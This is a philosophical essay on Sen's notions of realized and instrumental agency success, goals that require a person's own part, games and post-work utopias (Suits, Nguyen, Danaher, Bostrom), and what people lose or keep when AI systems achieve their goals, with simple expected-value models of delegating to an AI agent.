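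Groups can care about this too. Crocker's example is the Huaorani, a small people in the Ecuadorian Amazon, where oil extraction and new settlers are changing the region quickly. In one village they have kept a traditional way of living and added some modern tools, with literacy among the most valued. Crocker sees this mixture as the creative result of people deciding together what to keep and what to give up, and he thinks they have a right to make that decision. If a well-meaning ministry had worked out the same mixture and imposed it, the village would have the same houses and school, but someone else would have decided how its people were to live.

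This is a strong reason to give people a say, but a weaker reason to think that they must use it. In a passage that Crocker cites, Sen wants people to be able to take part in such decisions "if they so choose", and Crocker notes that Sen emphasizes the freedom to participate rather than the activity. A villager who goes fishing instead of attending the meeting still had the chance to take part, which the ministry would have taken from her.

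### Without the word "agency"

Sen can answer Keleher and Crocker without disputing their examples. In his Dewey Lectures he writes that from the perspective of agency we see a person as "a doer and a judge". His critics ask what the person did, but realized success concerns her as a judge, because it measures how the things she cares about are going by her own standards. It doesn't measure how much agency she has exercised. Sen covers her part in bringing those things about separately, as instrumental success. On this reading, saying that Alex has realized agency success when Bailey uses the wrong cake mix means only that one of Alex's aims has come about.

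Wells (2013), in *Reasoning about Development*, gives a reason to read Sen this way. He thinks philosophers often misunderstand Sen because they expect each of his terms to name a precise concept. For Wells, agency and well-being are aspects of a person, and each directs attention to certain information. His example is the fast that Gandhi began in 1932 to protest against untouchability and a British plan for separate electorates. The facts relevant to Gandhi's well-being are that he was badly nourished and had chosen to be. The facts relevant to his agency are that he put a moral concern above his own health and gained, among other things, a brief reconciliation with his rival B. R. Ambedkar. These descriptions are compatible. If Sen's terms work like this, the fact that realized success leaves out what the person did isn't much of an objection to it.

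But Sen sometimes writes as if agency requires action. In a later definition, which Crocker quotes, an agent is "someone who acts and brings about change", and Alex did nothing to bring about the accidental cake. Crocker argues that Sen's concept of agency developed from an empirical concept of human motivation into an ethical ideal of autonomy and action. That would explain much of the disagreement. If agency is about motivation, the point is that people aim at things besides their own welfare, and it makes sense to ask whether each aim has come about. But if agency is an ideal of action, people have to act to live up to it.

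The dispute about whether a windfall is an agency success is verbal. Without using that term, we can still ask whether Alex got what she wanted, whether she got it because she wanted it, and what she did towards getting it. Sen, Keleher and Crocker could agree on the answers for every cake that Bailey bakes, and Crocker already has his own term for a goal that comes about without the person's help. Keleher's usage is better, though, since most readers will take "agency success" to mean that the person did something.

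The name still matters in practice because people who value agency will want to promote whatever is called agency. Sen himself wants institutions to treat people as active agents of change, not passive recipients of benefits. Yet a government could satisfy its citizens' wishes by decree, as with the cigarette ban, and truthfully report high realized agency success. Citizens who read the report might think they had governed themselves.

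The measure has another weakness that a new name would not fix. *Agency goals, adaptation and capability sets*, which uses survey data on the educational and occupational aspirations of young people in Britain, points out that people's goals adapt to what they expect. Capability theorists have long made this complaint against utilitarians, and it also applies to anyone who measures disadvantage by whether people achieve their agency goals. By that measure, a girl who hoped to be a doctor and becomes a nurse is less successful than a girl who never hoped for more than a job in a shop and gets one. Counting only the goals that people worked for would not help, because the girl with modest hopes may have worked hard for her job.

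Without the word, the dispute is over whether the negotiator has anything of value that the newspaper reader lacks, given that the war would have ended on the same day without either of them. Neither Sen's definitions nor Crocker's conditions settle this. The example favours the view that she does, although she, like the relief worker, would have no reason to delay the result to keep her part in it. It also favours Bradford over Keleher on what to look for, because the negotiator's life stands out for ten years of difficult work that she understood. If she had only signed a petition, she would still have had instrumental success, but hardly anyone would think that her life differed much from the newspaper reader's.

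## Whether goals are ever purely about outcomes

The negotiator and the newspaper reader wanted the same thing, and neither minded who ended the war. The resident and her neighbour only seem to share a goal, because he wants to take part in the cleanup himself. So perhaps we need to ask what a person's goal was before we can say whether she has lost anything to an AI system.

On this view, the outcome theorist is right about some goals and wrong about others, but it is hard to tell the two kinds apart. Some philosophers think that whatever a person intends, she intends to do it herself.

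### How the result came about

Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences may depend on who makes a choice and how they make it. He imagines a guest at a garden party who can see which chair is the most comfortable. She would be delighted if the host led her to it, but she won't rush over and take it. This is puzzling if we look only at where people sit, because she leaves the chair she likes most empty. Sen's explanation is that she cares about the comprehensive outcome, which includes the process, and not just the culmination outcome, which here is the seating. Being led to the best chair by the host is a different comprehensive outcome from grabbing it.

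The guest cares whether she plays a part in getting the chair, and she would rather not. Prizes and apologies are similar, since they are worth less to someone who had to ask for them. Telling an AI assistant to reserve the chair before anyone else arrived wouldn't solve the guest's problem, because she would still have grabbed it.

In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2009) describes Kim, who decides to stay at home one Sunday. If thugs drag him out and dump him in a gutter, he has plainly lost his freedom. But suppose they instead order him to stay in the house and threaten to punish him severely if he leaves. Kim spends Sunday at home as he had planned, so the culmination outcome is the same as if the thugs had never come. Sen argues that Kim has still lost opportunities, because he can't go for a walk or change his mind, and he can't freely choose to stay in.

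Very few people have goals that concern the culmination outcome alone, at least if they describe it narrowly. The resident may say that she only wants a clean river, but she would be appalled if her AI agent had the families upstream evicted. She wants a clean river with the families still in their houses, which isn't an own-part goal because an AI agent could achieve all of it. A comprehensive outcome can include fairness, honesty and other people's consent, and an AI system may be able to respect all of these, so the only thing it can't supply by itself is her own part in achieving the outcome.

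### Where the two kinds of success coincide

Suppose a resident's goal is only that the river be clean, and does not include playing an active part in cleaning it. An AI system working alone can clean the river, so it can give her complete realized success, though no instrumental success.

Her neighbour's goal includes both *x* and *p*, so his realized success already requires him to take part. Instrumental success also requires him to take an active part in bringing about *x* and *p* together, which he does whenever he takes an active part in cleaning the river, because taking part makes *p* true. The two kinds of success therefore coincide for him, and an AI system working alone can give him neither. Making the system better at cleaning rivers doesn't help him and may even make things worse, since once the river is clean he has nothing left to clean.

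The result holds only if "part" means the same in the neighbour's goal as in Sen's definition. Ferrero (2013), in *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?*, gives an example in which the two meanings differ. Someone intends to exercise tomorrow, expects to be too lazy, and sets up a device that will manipulate him into exercising anyway. His goal is that he, and nobody else, should exercise, and tomorrow he does. But Ferrero thinks that he then acts somewhat like another person who had been talked into exercising. An AI system could similarly manipulate the neighbour into picking up a shovel when he would rather stay in bed. If all he wanted was to have shovelled, he has realized success, but it is doubtful that he was active in the way instrumental success requires. Most people who want to play a part would not settle for that, so the two kinds of success usually occur together.

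Realized and instrumental success can also differ when the goal concerns a group. Suppose another townswoman thinks the town should clean up its own mess, but doesn't care whether she takes part. If she has flu on the day the others clean the river, she has realized success without instrumental success. If an AI system had cleaned the river alone, she would not have had realized success either, because her goal is for the town to do the cleaning.

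### Whether people can intend only their own actions

If every goal included the person's own part in achieving it, nobody would have outcome-only goals, and an AI system working alone could never achieve anyone's goals. One argument that every goal does include this part starts from intention. The philosopher Annette Baier, whom Ferrero quotes, holds that a person's intentions must concern her "own future actions". Ferrero calls this the own action condition. Ordinary grammar supports it, since people usually intend *to do* something. If a woman says she intends that the river be clean, it sounds like shorthand for intending to do whatever it takes to get it clean. She can wish for things that nobody could bring about, but she can't intend them.

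Bellido Flores reaches a similar conclusion with the example of a writer who must choose between his health and the cigarettes that he thinks keep his writing sharp. If his relatives freeze his bank accounts so that he can't buy cigarettes, he may get healthier, but she argues that he hasn't achieved a goal of his own, because nobody can reach an agency goal without agency.

The relatives have overruled him, though, which is enough to explain why his better health isn't his success. Suppose instead that he had already decided to stop smoking, and a bout of flu then took away his taste for tobacco. Nobody has overruled him, and although he did nothing to bring the change about, it would be strange to tell him that he hadn't got what he wanted. The case of the frozen accounts shows that coercion can spoil a success, but it doesn't show that every goal includes playing a part in achieving it.

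Ferrero thinks that the own action condition rests on a confusion between what a person intends and what it takes to carry out an intention. Suppose the resident intends to get the river cleaned, and the factory stops polluting for its own reasons. Her desire for a clean river is satisfied, but she hasn't achieved what she intended, because Ferrero holds that an achievement must come about through the person's intention, without a fluke along the way. This requirement on achievement can be mistaken for part of her goal, which leads to the conclusion that she must have intended to clean the river herself.

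Ferrero replies that this requirement comes with every intention, so it doesn't show what she in particular was after. Her intention differs from an intention to mend the church roof only in being about the river. Her efforts have to start with her, but they needn't be aimed at her own actions. People can pursue goals by relying on others, or by watching over something that is already going well and being ready to step in.

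Ferrero illustrates this with a party. He intends to be there tonight and doesn't care how, so it would be fine if someone carried him there asleep. He may also plan to drive, simply because that is the easiest way to get there. Or he may want to show off his new car and have no interest in the party unless he drives. Applied to the river, the three intentions are:

- I intend that the river be clean.
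- I intend that the river be clean, and I plan to get it clean by campaigning.
- I intend that the river be clean through my campaigning.

Someone who plans to campaign for a clean river can drop the plan without regret if a better way turns up. Her goal includes her own part only if she intends that the river be clean *through* her campaigning. Ferrero says she then also has a reason to stop anyone else from taking those steps instead. He grants that people often have such intentions, and leaves open whether they should care about them.

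Philosophers still disagree about the own action condition, the claim that a person can intend only her own actions. Kirk Ludwig argues that "intending that" something happens should be read as "intending to" do something. *I intend that we J* (2020), a conference talk, challenges his argument and defends the possibility of intending that a group do something without intending to contribute to it. Even if the condition is true, it doesn't follow that every goal is an own-part goal, because Sen's measure covers what a person values and aims at on reflection. She may intend only to make phone calls and write letters, and still value the clean river she is working for.

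Bequests are a good test of whether a goal is only about its outcome, since the person who makes one can't be there to carry it out. Keleher describes executors paying for a cousin's education, where the dead man's only part was to write his will. Suppose the cousin had won a full scholarship the week before he died, and nobody told him. If he wanted her to get an education, his goal was achieved without his money. If he wanted to be the one who paid for it, the scholarship prevented that. He might have written the same will in either case. Similarly, a benefactor might fund a library because she wants her town to have one or because she wants to be the one who gives it.

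The exile who wants her country free is usually like the man who wanted his cousin educated. She would celebrate the dictator's fall even if she had done nothing to bring him down. But she might be uneasy if a foreign army had overthrown him. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that a people who receive their liberty from others are unlikely to keep it. If she is uneasy for Mill's reason, she still cares only about the outcome, because her worry is that the freedom won't last. Someone else might want her people to have freed themselves even if freedom would last equally well either way. Her goal then includes her country's role in winning its freedom, though not necessarily her own role.

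These cases don't prove that people have outcome-only goals, since the exile might be deceiving herself about what would please her. But her joy is evidence that she doesn't secretly want to be the liberator, and anyone who claims she does needs evidence other than the theory that everybody wants to achieve their goals themselves.

### The result machine

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagines a machine that would leave a person's results in place but remove her part in them. It is the last in a short series of imaginary machines. The most famous would give a person any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank. Nozick expects most people to refuse it, partly because they want to do things and not only feel as if they were doing them. He adds a transformation machine that would first turn her into the kind of person she wants to be. Then he asks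 whether she is still missing the chance to make a difference in the world, and introduces the result machine, which "produces in the world any result you would produce" and makes her contribution to anything she would have done with other people.

With a result machine running, the resident's letters would reach the council and her neighbours' campaign would go exactly as well as if she had been there. If she doesn't want to use it, her reason can't be that the river or the neighbours would suffer. Nozick says the most disturbing thing about these machines is "their living of our lives for us". He doesn't argue for this and gives the result machine only a sentence, so the example depends on readers sharing his reaction.

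Many people will share the reluctance to use Nozick's result machine, but the machine produces only what its user would have produced herself. Anyone who gives her own part even the slightest weight therefore has a reason to refuse it. Her refusal shows that she values her part, but not how much. People turn to AI systems for results they couldn't get alone, or couldn't get so soon, so she might sensibly refuse the machine and still let an AI system clean the river if it is three times as likely as she is to succeed.

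The result machine also takes over everything at once. The resident may not mind who cleans the river, does her taxes or repairs her roof, but still want a life in which she achieves some of her goals herself. This is also an own-part goal, but it isn't tied to any particular task. She could hand over her goals one at a time, without objecting to any handover, and end up with the life that Nozick finds disturbing. Sen can count this goal because he counts the totality of a person's considered goals, but someone who examined her goals one by one would miss it.

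Pretending to give people a part does not solve the problem. When Nozick returned to the subject in 1989, he remarked that few parents would wish their children a life of satisfactions that rested on undetected deceptions. One of his examples is a person who takes pride in artistic work that friends and critics only pretend to admire. An AI system could scatter bottles along the riverbank each morning for the neighbour to pick up. He might go home happy, but he would not have got what he wanted, which was to help clean the river.

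Nozick's later discussion also raises a problem for the view that everything depends on what a person's goals contain. He says that being connected to reality, which includes changing it ourselves, is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. Someone might become so used to AI systems that she no longer wants to do anything herself. All her goals are outcome-only, the systems achieve them, and her realized success is complete. Nozick could still say that she is missing something important, which someone who looks only at the content of her goals can't say. This is no objection to measuring how far she succeeds by her own standards, but such a measure doesn't assess whether those standards are good.

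### Who would be disappointed

We can test whether a person's goal includes her own part in achieving it by asking whether she would be disappointed to learn that someone else had achieved it. The resident returns from a month abroad, finds the river clean and is delighted. Her neighbour is glad that it is clean, but sorry that he had no part in the work.

Writing a novel is usually different. Suppose a woman has planned for years to write about her grandmother's village, and a stranger publishes a wonderful novel about it. If she wanted people to remember the village, she may be glad. Most would-be novelists would be crushed, and they would not feel much better if an AI system offered them a finished manuscript to publish under their own names. Some would accept it, though, because they wanted to be known as novelists, and the manuscript would achieve that as long as nobody found out. So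 "I want to write a novel" can express a goal about the book, the author's reputation or the writing, and only the last requires the person to do the writing.

Raising a child is the hardest of these cases, because parents care so much about both the outcome and their own part in it. A mother who returns after years in prison and finds that her parents have brought up her daughter well will reasonably feel both enormous relief and grief for the years she missed. In the biblical story of Solomon's judgment, two women claim the same baby, and the king proposes to cut it in half. The real mother badly wants to bring up her son, but she begs the king to give him to the other woman because she would rather lose him than see him killed. If her goal were strictly that he should grow up in her care, his growing up in another house would satisfy it no better than his death, and hardly anyone has a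 goal like that about a person they love.

Disappointment can be misleading, since a campaigner who learns that the river is already clean may miss the company, the salary or the prospect of seeing her name in the newspaper. To set these aside, she can imagine getting all of them from another campaign and ask whether she would still be sorry. Her reaction may also depend on who achieves the goal instead of her. A novelist might be happy for her sister to write the village's story but hate the idea of a machine writing it. She then cares that the author is human, which is a preference about the comprehensive outcome but doesn't require her to play any part. It is therefore worth asking separately about another person and an AI system.

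People can also be wrong about how they would feel. A new mother who lets a machine do the night feeds may feel relieved for months but regret it years later. Others may feel brief envy that they would reject on reflection, and Sen counts only considered goals.

Ferrero's point about stopping other people suggests a better test, because it concerns what a person would give up. Suppose the public agency's boats can clear the river on Friday, and the neighbour's volunteers are due on Saturday. If he wouldn't ask the agency to wait even one day, his own part can't matter much to him. If he would ask it to wait ten years, he cares more about his part than about the river. Most people would fall somewhere in between. Experiments on how much people will pay to keep control of a choice rely on the same idea.

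### When both matter

For goals with both elements, whether to delegate depends on how much each is worth and on the chances of success. Suppose a clean river is worth *a* to the resident, whoever cleans it, and having played a part in cleaning it would add *b*. She has a 0.3 chance of success if she works alone, and an AI system has a 0.9 chance if it works alone. She gets the extra *b* only if she succeeds, so the expected values are:

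- Doing it herself: 0.3(*a* + *b*)
- Delegating it: 0.9*a*

Delegation is better when 0.9*a* is greater than 0.3*a* + 0.3*b*, which simplifies to *b* < 2*a*. So she should let the AI system do it if her own part is worth less than twice as much to her as the clean river itself.

If her chance of success is *s* and the AI system's is *t*, she should delegate when *b* is less than (*t*/*s* − 1)*a*. Raising the system's chance from 0.9 to 1 would raise this threshold only from 2*a* to about 2.3*a*. If the system's chance stayed at 0.9 and she learned enough about campaigning to raise her own from 0.3 to 0.6, the threshold would fall to 0.5*a*. Training her would therefore lower the threshold more than further progress in AI could raise it. If their chances are equal, as with Nozick's result machine, any positive *b* is enough reason to do it herself.

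She could also work with the system. Suppose that this gives her a 0.7 chance, because she is slower than the machine and makes some mistakes, and that help doesn't reduce the value of her part. If the clean river is worth 10, the expected values are:

| Value of her own part (*b*) | She works alone | She works with the AI system | The AI system works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 9 |
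| 5 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 9 |
| 20 | 9 | 21 | 9 |
| 30 | 12 | 28 | 9 |

Working together beats working alone in every row, and it beats full delegation when her part is worth more than two sevenths of *a*, or about 2.9. The threshold of 2*a* therefore often overstates the case for delegation. But this assumes that a part played with so much help is worth as much as one played without it. If help halved the value of her part, *b* would have to exceed about 5.7 for working together to beat full delegation.

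An AI agent that knew only that she wanted the river clean would leave *b* out and take over whenever its chance of success was higher than hers. With a *b* of 30, that would give her an expected value of 9, when she could have had 12 by herself or 28 by working with it. Perrier (2026) gives a general model of this kind of mistake in *Post-AGI Economies*. In the model, a person's welfare depends on the goods she receives, her rights to make her own decisions, and the institutions around her. An AI delegate may pursue a different objective, and Perrier counts the difference between that objective and her welfare as a cost of delegating. Perrier assumes that autonomy has value, citing philosophers and economists in support, so the model can't show how large *b* is for anyone.

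The simple sum also assigns no value to a failed attempt. Suppose trying is worth *c* to the resident whether or not she succeeds. Even if *b* is zero, she should do the work herself if *c* is more than 0.6*a*. That threshold is much lower than 2*a* because she gets *c* even if she fails. A would-be novelist with a 0.3 chance of finishing may reasonably decide to write for this reason alone.

How large *b* can reasonably be also depends on whose good *a* represents. If the novel never appears, the main loser is probably the woman who wanted to write it, so she is free to let *b* be many times larger than *a*. The river belongs to everyone who lives beside it, and in the famine *a* includes the lives of the hungry. A relief worker whose *b* was more than twice that *a* would be calculating correctly if she insisted on running the convoys herself, but she would be wrong to care so much about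 her own part.

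## The view that people can take up goals only they can reach

If people can choose own-part goals like the neighbour's, they can still have instrumental success even if AI systems do every task better than any human.

Defenders of this view have to show that people can choose to take up goals only they can reach, and that achieving those goals is worthwhile. Games are their best evidence. Card players start caring about winning tricks when someone deals the cards, and most of them think the evening was well spent.

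### How a game is built

The philosopher Bernard Suits analysed games in an essay and later in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a comic dialogue about play and the ideal life. Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, notices that a long-distance runner can have three goals at once. She may want to cross the finish line ahead of the others, to win, and to take part in a race. She could cross the line first by cutting across the infield, but then she wouldn't have won, and she could take part in the race and lose. According to Suits, a game has four elements:

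1. A goal that someone could describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball's being in a hole. Suits calls this the pre-lusory goal, from the Latin word for game.
2. Means that the rules permit. Shooting a boxer would keep him down for the count of ten, but it would not win the match.
3. Rules that forbid the most efficient means. A golfer may not carry the ball to the hole.
4. The lusory attitude, which is the player's acceptance of these rules just because they make the activity possible.

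His short version is that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

The pre-lusory goal in golf, getting the ball in the hole, is an outcome-only goal, so a machine can reach it by dropping the ball in. Winning is an own-part goal because the golfer wins only if she gets the ball there herself, with her clubs. A robot that followed every rule of golf and finished in fewer strokes would not have won on her behalf.

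Suits shows how strange this looks from outside with a conversation between two travellers. Smith wants to get from A to C to hear a concert, and someone tells him that a rule forbids the quick route through B, though B isn't dangerous. He asks Jones, who is making the same trip, to sign a petition against the rule, and Jones refuses because he is in a race, which Smith has wandered into. Jones has no particular interest in being at C. He wants to get there before Robinson, without going through B. An AI system that carried people straight from A to C would be a great help to Smith but no use to Jones.

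Smith might still wonder why anyone would want to race. Suits answers that people play to develop capacities that ordinary life doesn't call for. Someone who loves running can run for a bus, but only when she is late, and if she leaves home late on purpose she has invented a game. A good golf swing is useful only in golf. By this reasoning, people would need games more if AI systems did more of their work, because ordinary life would call for fewer of their capacities. In *The Grasshopper*, Suits imagines a world in which machines do everything productive, and concludes that people there would do nothing but play games.

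### Playing for the sake of the struggle

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that game players routinely care about goals they know to be arbitrary. In *Games and the Art of Agency* (2019), he distinguishes achievement play, in which someone plays because she wants to win or wants what winning brings, from striving play, in which she takes up the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle. One person can do both, as when she plays poker for the money and the fun.

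Nguyen took up racquetball with his wife for their health and enjoyment. The game is fun only if he tries hard to win. But if a professional offered free lessons to him alone, he might well refuse, because he would start beating her every time. An achievement player would have no reason to refuse. Nguyen also cites what he calls stupid games, which are fun only if the players try to win and funniest when they fail. In one of them, everyone wears a paper bag and blunders about the room pulling bags off other people's heads. The last person still wearing one has won, and the others enjoy seeing how long she takes to realise.

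This makes it harder to say what the player has succeeded in. At a board game night, people may care intensely about green tokens while they play, though they had no interest in them before the game and lose it afterward. Nguyen calls such goals disposable ends. Sen counts the goals that a person values on reflection, which don't include the tokens. A striving player's considered goal is to have a good contest. She reaches it by playing, even if she loses, so her instrumental success doesn't depend on being better than anyone, human or machine.

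She can't pursue this goal half-heartedly, though. Nguyen tells of a ten-year-old who so enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly that he kept giving his father money to keep the game going. The boy hadn't understood that, during the game, players have to put out of their minds that they want to win only for the sake of the struggle, and treat winning almost as if it mattered for itself. An AI assistant that suggested good moves would be no help to a striving player, because she would win more often but lose the struggle she was playing for.

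Philosophers disagree about what makes the struggle valuable. If it is difficulty, as in Bradford's account of achievement, then the harder game is better, at least up to the limit of what people can do. Nguyen thinks much of the value is aesthetic. A spectator can see that a chess move is elegant, but only the player experiences finding it and having her abilities just match the problem. Easy games can offer such experiences too. On either account, the struggle can still be valuable in a world of very capable machines, because a machine that solves a problem easily doesn't make it easier for the player or take away her experience of solving it.

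### Purposes in a world without need

In *Automation and Utopia*, the legal scholar John Danaher (2019) applies this idea to a future without work. He welcomes machines that take over people's jobs, since he thinks work is bad for most people most of the time. But he expects automation to spread into the rest of life, where it can block achievement and turn people into "moral patients", who receive benefits without bringing about change. One remedy is for people to merge with technology to keep up. Danaher has doubts about how practical or desirable that would be, and he prefers a retreat into virtual worlds.

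He describes a life of this kind in a chapter from the same year, *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*. People would leave science, economic production and the relief of suffering largely to machines, and spend their time on family, friends and game-like pursuits. He adds to Suits's definition that a game must be trivial, meaning it serves no larger purpose. Winning may bring pleasure or improve a player's character, but it doesn't cure anyone or add to human knowledge. The skills and friendships people develop through games are still real.

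Danaher's most persuasive example is craft. Nobody needs a blacksmith to make a sword by hand, and machines can make tables more cheaply than carpenters. Making swords by hand is already close to being a game in Suits's sense, and Danaher thinks that only the craftsman's need for payment keeps it from being one. He argues that removing this need would free the blacksmith to do the work well, without cutting corners to make a profit.

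In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a more extreme future. Hammerton (2024), who reviewed the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes "shallow redundancy", in which machines do all the paid work, from "deep redundancy", in which they make almost any human effort unnecessary. Tiny robots could exercise a person's muscles while she sleeps, and brain editing could teach her a language, so she would have no practical reason to exercise or study.

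Bostrom suggests that people could then give themselves what he calls artificial purposes. In an interview about the book, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he explains that such a goal has to limit how people reach it, because otherwise they would ask their AI system to do it. He also thinks some purposes would remain without anyone having to invent them. For example, if A cares about B and B wants A to do something personally, A can give B what B wants only by doing it.

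A woman's father is in hospital and wants her to visit. She may be tired and have no wish to take part in anything. She only wants him to have what he wants, but he wants her company, so a charming robot could not take her place. By visiting, she has instrumental success without valuing her own part for itself. Williams's charge of self-indulgence doesn't apply to her either, because she is thinking about her father. This is a better case for the view than any game, because her visit matters to someone whether or not she enjoys it.

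The father's wish has to be more than a way to keep his daughter busy. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* describes a scheme in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and calls it "a little gimmicky". If A wants the climb only to give B a purpose, and B climbs only to please A, neither has any other reason to care whether anyone climbs. The father, by contrast, would want to see his daughter even if she were already too busy. Bostrom calls the bare two-person case "a bit hokey" and thinks traditions are a subtler and more common example. If a tradition calls on a community's own members to take part in a religious ritual, the community can't keep the ritual up by building robots to perform it.

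Purposes of this kind depend on what other people continue to want. A person cannot take them up by her own choice alone, as she could golf, because she cannot decide whether someone else will want her company. In the interview, the host mentions a friend who still prefers to discuss her problems with him, although some of her friends would rather talk to an AI system. Bostrom thinks artificial companions may become better company than many people.

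### When a machine could finish the job

A man spends the winter making a table, knowing that a machine could deliver a better one by morning. He is wasting his time if he only wants a table, but not if he wants to make one. People have long turned down shortcuts like this, and New Statesman (2019) gives the example of a mountain climber who would refuse a helicopter ride.

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match, and programs on ordinary phones now play better than any human being. People still join chess clubs, enter tournaments, and compete for the world title. Players study with these programs at home, but consulting one during a tournament game is cheating. In Suits's terms, a player who does so has broken a rule that makes the game possible, so she hasn't won even if she checkmates her opponent.

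A chess analyst who hoped to discover the best reply to some opening has lost that goal, because a program can now tell her the answer. But the two players at the board still have their goal, because each wants to beat the other. So chess is good evidence that people can stay absorbed in an activity that machines do much better. It is weaker evidence that games could fill a whole life, because most chess players also have jobs, or families who rely on them, and play in their spare time.

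The philosopher Christopher Yorke doubts that games could fill a life. As Danaher reports on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Yorke complains that Suits urges people to start devising the games of utopia now but is vague about what they would be like. *The intelligibility and adequacy of late-stage utopian games* (2024) sets out Yorke's dilemma. If the games resemble ours, they won't keep immortal people from boredom, and if they are very different, we can't know whether to want them. The paper replies that we already play "open games", which players try to keep going rather than finish, as when two people see how long they can keep a ball in the air. This makes the games easier to imagine but doesn't show that anyone would still enjoy them after a thousand years. People with ordinary lifespans don't face that problem.

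Machines that are ready to help can put some goals out of reach even when nobody asks for help. A climber may think that Everest counts only if she could die there. She can turn down a helicopter at base camp, but if a machine will always pull her out of a crevasse, the danger she wanted is gone. Astral Codex Ten discusses Bostrom's passing suggestion of "utopia-free zones", where no such rescue is available, and asks what should happen if a dying climber changes her mind. Most people would want the machine to save her. If it would, she couldn't reach her goal, though a climber who wanted only a difficult route could still have one.

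Prediction may be a bigger threat than rescue. Astral Codex Ten imagines that scientists know exactly how genes and training determine what each person can lift, so a computer can predict the result of a weightlifting contest years ahead. The athletes would still have to lift the weights, but the contest would lose most of its interest. Chess avoids this problem for now because players can't see the computer's evaluation during the game and often make mistakes. So an activity may need some uncertainty to be worth doing, even when no machine can do it for the person.

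### Curing a disease

Games could be as absorbing as Nguyen says and still be a poor substitute for medical research. Nguyen points out that designers make the obstacles in games for human minds to solve, whereas nobody designed cancer that way. Games can therefore suit people's abilities much better than research does. But researchers who have worked on a disease for twenty years put up with tedious work that suits them poorly because they want patients to live, and games such as golf do not help patients.

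She can't solve the problem by turning her research into a game that forbids AI help. Jones harms nobody when he goes the long way round, but if she kept an AI system from working on the disease so that she could cure it herself, she would be making the relief worker's mistake. Danaher's requirement that games be trivial is useful here, because people can reasonably add obstacles only where nobody badly needs the result.

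Once the AI system has found the cure, she could try to work it out again without looking at the answer. She would use many of the same skills and might feel the same thrill on solving it, but the patients would already be well. The first cure for a disease can also happen only once, unlike a round of golf, which players can start again every Sunday.

Danaher considers the objection that people would lead a "lesser" existence if they left knowledge and the relief of suffering to machines. He replies that human good has many parts, and that it is hard to rank lives that combine them differently. That is true of lives in general, but this researcher can probably say which of two lives she would have preferred. Danaher also argues that people may have a duty to step aside. If self-driving cars were safer, for example, it would be wrong to insist on driving and put others at risk. This argument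 is stronger, but it only shows that she ought to give up her part, and she could still lose something by doing so.

Bostrom faces a similar objection from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning in life. As Hammerton presents it, the theory requires a person to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, which people in a world of deep redundancy could hardly do. Bostrom replies by asking why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates what is good. Perhaps it is enough for a meaningful life, but loving a good result is different from bringing it about, so the researcher would still lack the instrumental success she wanted.

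Bostrom also suggests that people would come to care about different things. He compares minor reasons for action, such as honouring one's ancestors, to stars, which are in the sky all day but can't be seen until the sun sets. Urgent needs take up our attention now, and if machines met them all, it would make sense to care more about these minor reasons. This may well be right, but people also change their goals in this way when they are disappointed. A researcher who takes up chess because no disease is left for her to cure may be appreciating something she used to overlook, or she may be making the best of a loss.

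### One activity, two goals

Sorting whole activities into those people could keep and those they would lose is misleading, because people usually pursue more than one goal in an activity.

| Activity | A goal that needs the person's own part | A goal that an AI system could reach for her |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beating a friend | Finding the best move |
| Woodwork | Making a table | Having a good table |
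| Medical research | Working out how a disease develops | Curing the patients |
| A hospital visit | Giving her father his daughter's company | Making sure that he gets the right medicine |
| A religious fast | Keeping the fast | None |
| Paid work | Doing the job well | Supporting her family |

A person can keep all the goals in the middle column if she wants to, and AI systems can give her realized success in the goals on the right. But she may lose the chance to pursue both at once. A carpenter whose family needs a table can use her skill and be useful at the same time. If a machine can make the table, she can still use her skill, but her family would have had a table anyway. Chess players lose little, because nobody depended on the results of their games. Nurses, farmers and scientists lose a good deal more, because much of what they like about using their skills is that other people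 depend on the result.

The strongest example of such a goal is caring for someone who wants one's own company. The daughter's visit takes effort, and her father would miss it if she stayed at home. Much of raising a child is similar. A machine might handle the night feeds and the arithmetic homework, and a parent who cares only that her child is fed and can do sums would lose nothing by letting it. But a child who wants his mother at the school play can't get that from anyone else, including a machine.

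## Whose success it is when an AI does the work

The delegated cleanup, in which the resident gave one instruction and her AI agent did the rest, from filing the complaints to hiring the contractors, is still unsettled. She has instrumental success if she played an active part, but Sen doesn't specify how active a part has to be. At least five tests are plausible:

- Difference: the river would have stayed dirty without her.
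- Decisions: she made the decisions that shaped the cleanup.
- Wish: the river is clean because she wanted it clean.
- Effort: her skill and effort produced the result.
- Answerability: she would have had to answer for the cleanup if it had gone wrong.

The resident who led the campaign passes all five, so in her case it doesn't matter which one we use. The resident who delegated passes only some of them.

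| Test | Does she pass? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | Yes | Her agent would have done nothing without the instruction |
| Decisions | Barely | She chose the goal, and the agent chose everything else |
| Wish | Yes | The agent acted on her instruction |
| Effort | No | She typed one sentence |
| Answerability | Probably | People would complain to her if the contractors ruined a field |

### Choosing between the tests

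She passes Difference only because nobody else was about to act. If her neighbour had been going to give his own agent the same instruction the next day, the river would have become clean without her, and she would fail despite doing the same thing. In a town where most people have AI agents, somebody else's agent will often be ready to do the job, so hardly anyone will pass.

Crowds raise a similar problem. D'Agata (2017), in *Agency, socially contemplated*, retells a story in which Anna, who thinks global corporations are undermining democracy, joins a demonstration. D'Agata points out that Anna can't succeed if hardly anyone else turns up. But if ten thousand people turn up, the demonstration would probably succeed without her, and by Difference none of the ten thousand played a part. We could ask instead whether her action was one of the causes of the result, but the staff of the power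 station that supplied an AI agent's electricity would also pass that test.

The Decisions test is hard to apply because a person can make many decisions that have little effect on the result. If the agent had sent the resident forty requests for approval and she had approved them all unread, she would have made forty-one decisions but played no larger part than before. A decision should count only if she had some idea of the alternatives and a different choice would have led to a different result. This makes the test a matter of degree, which seems right.

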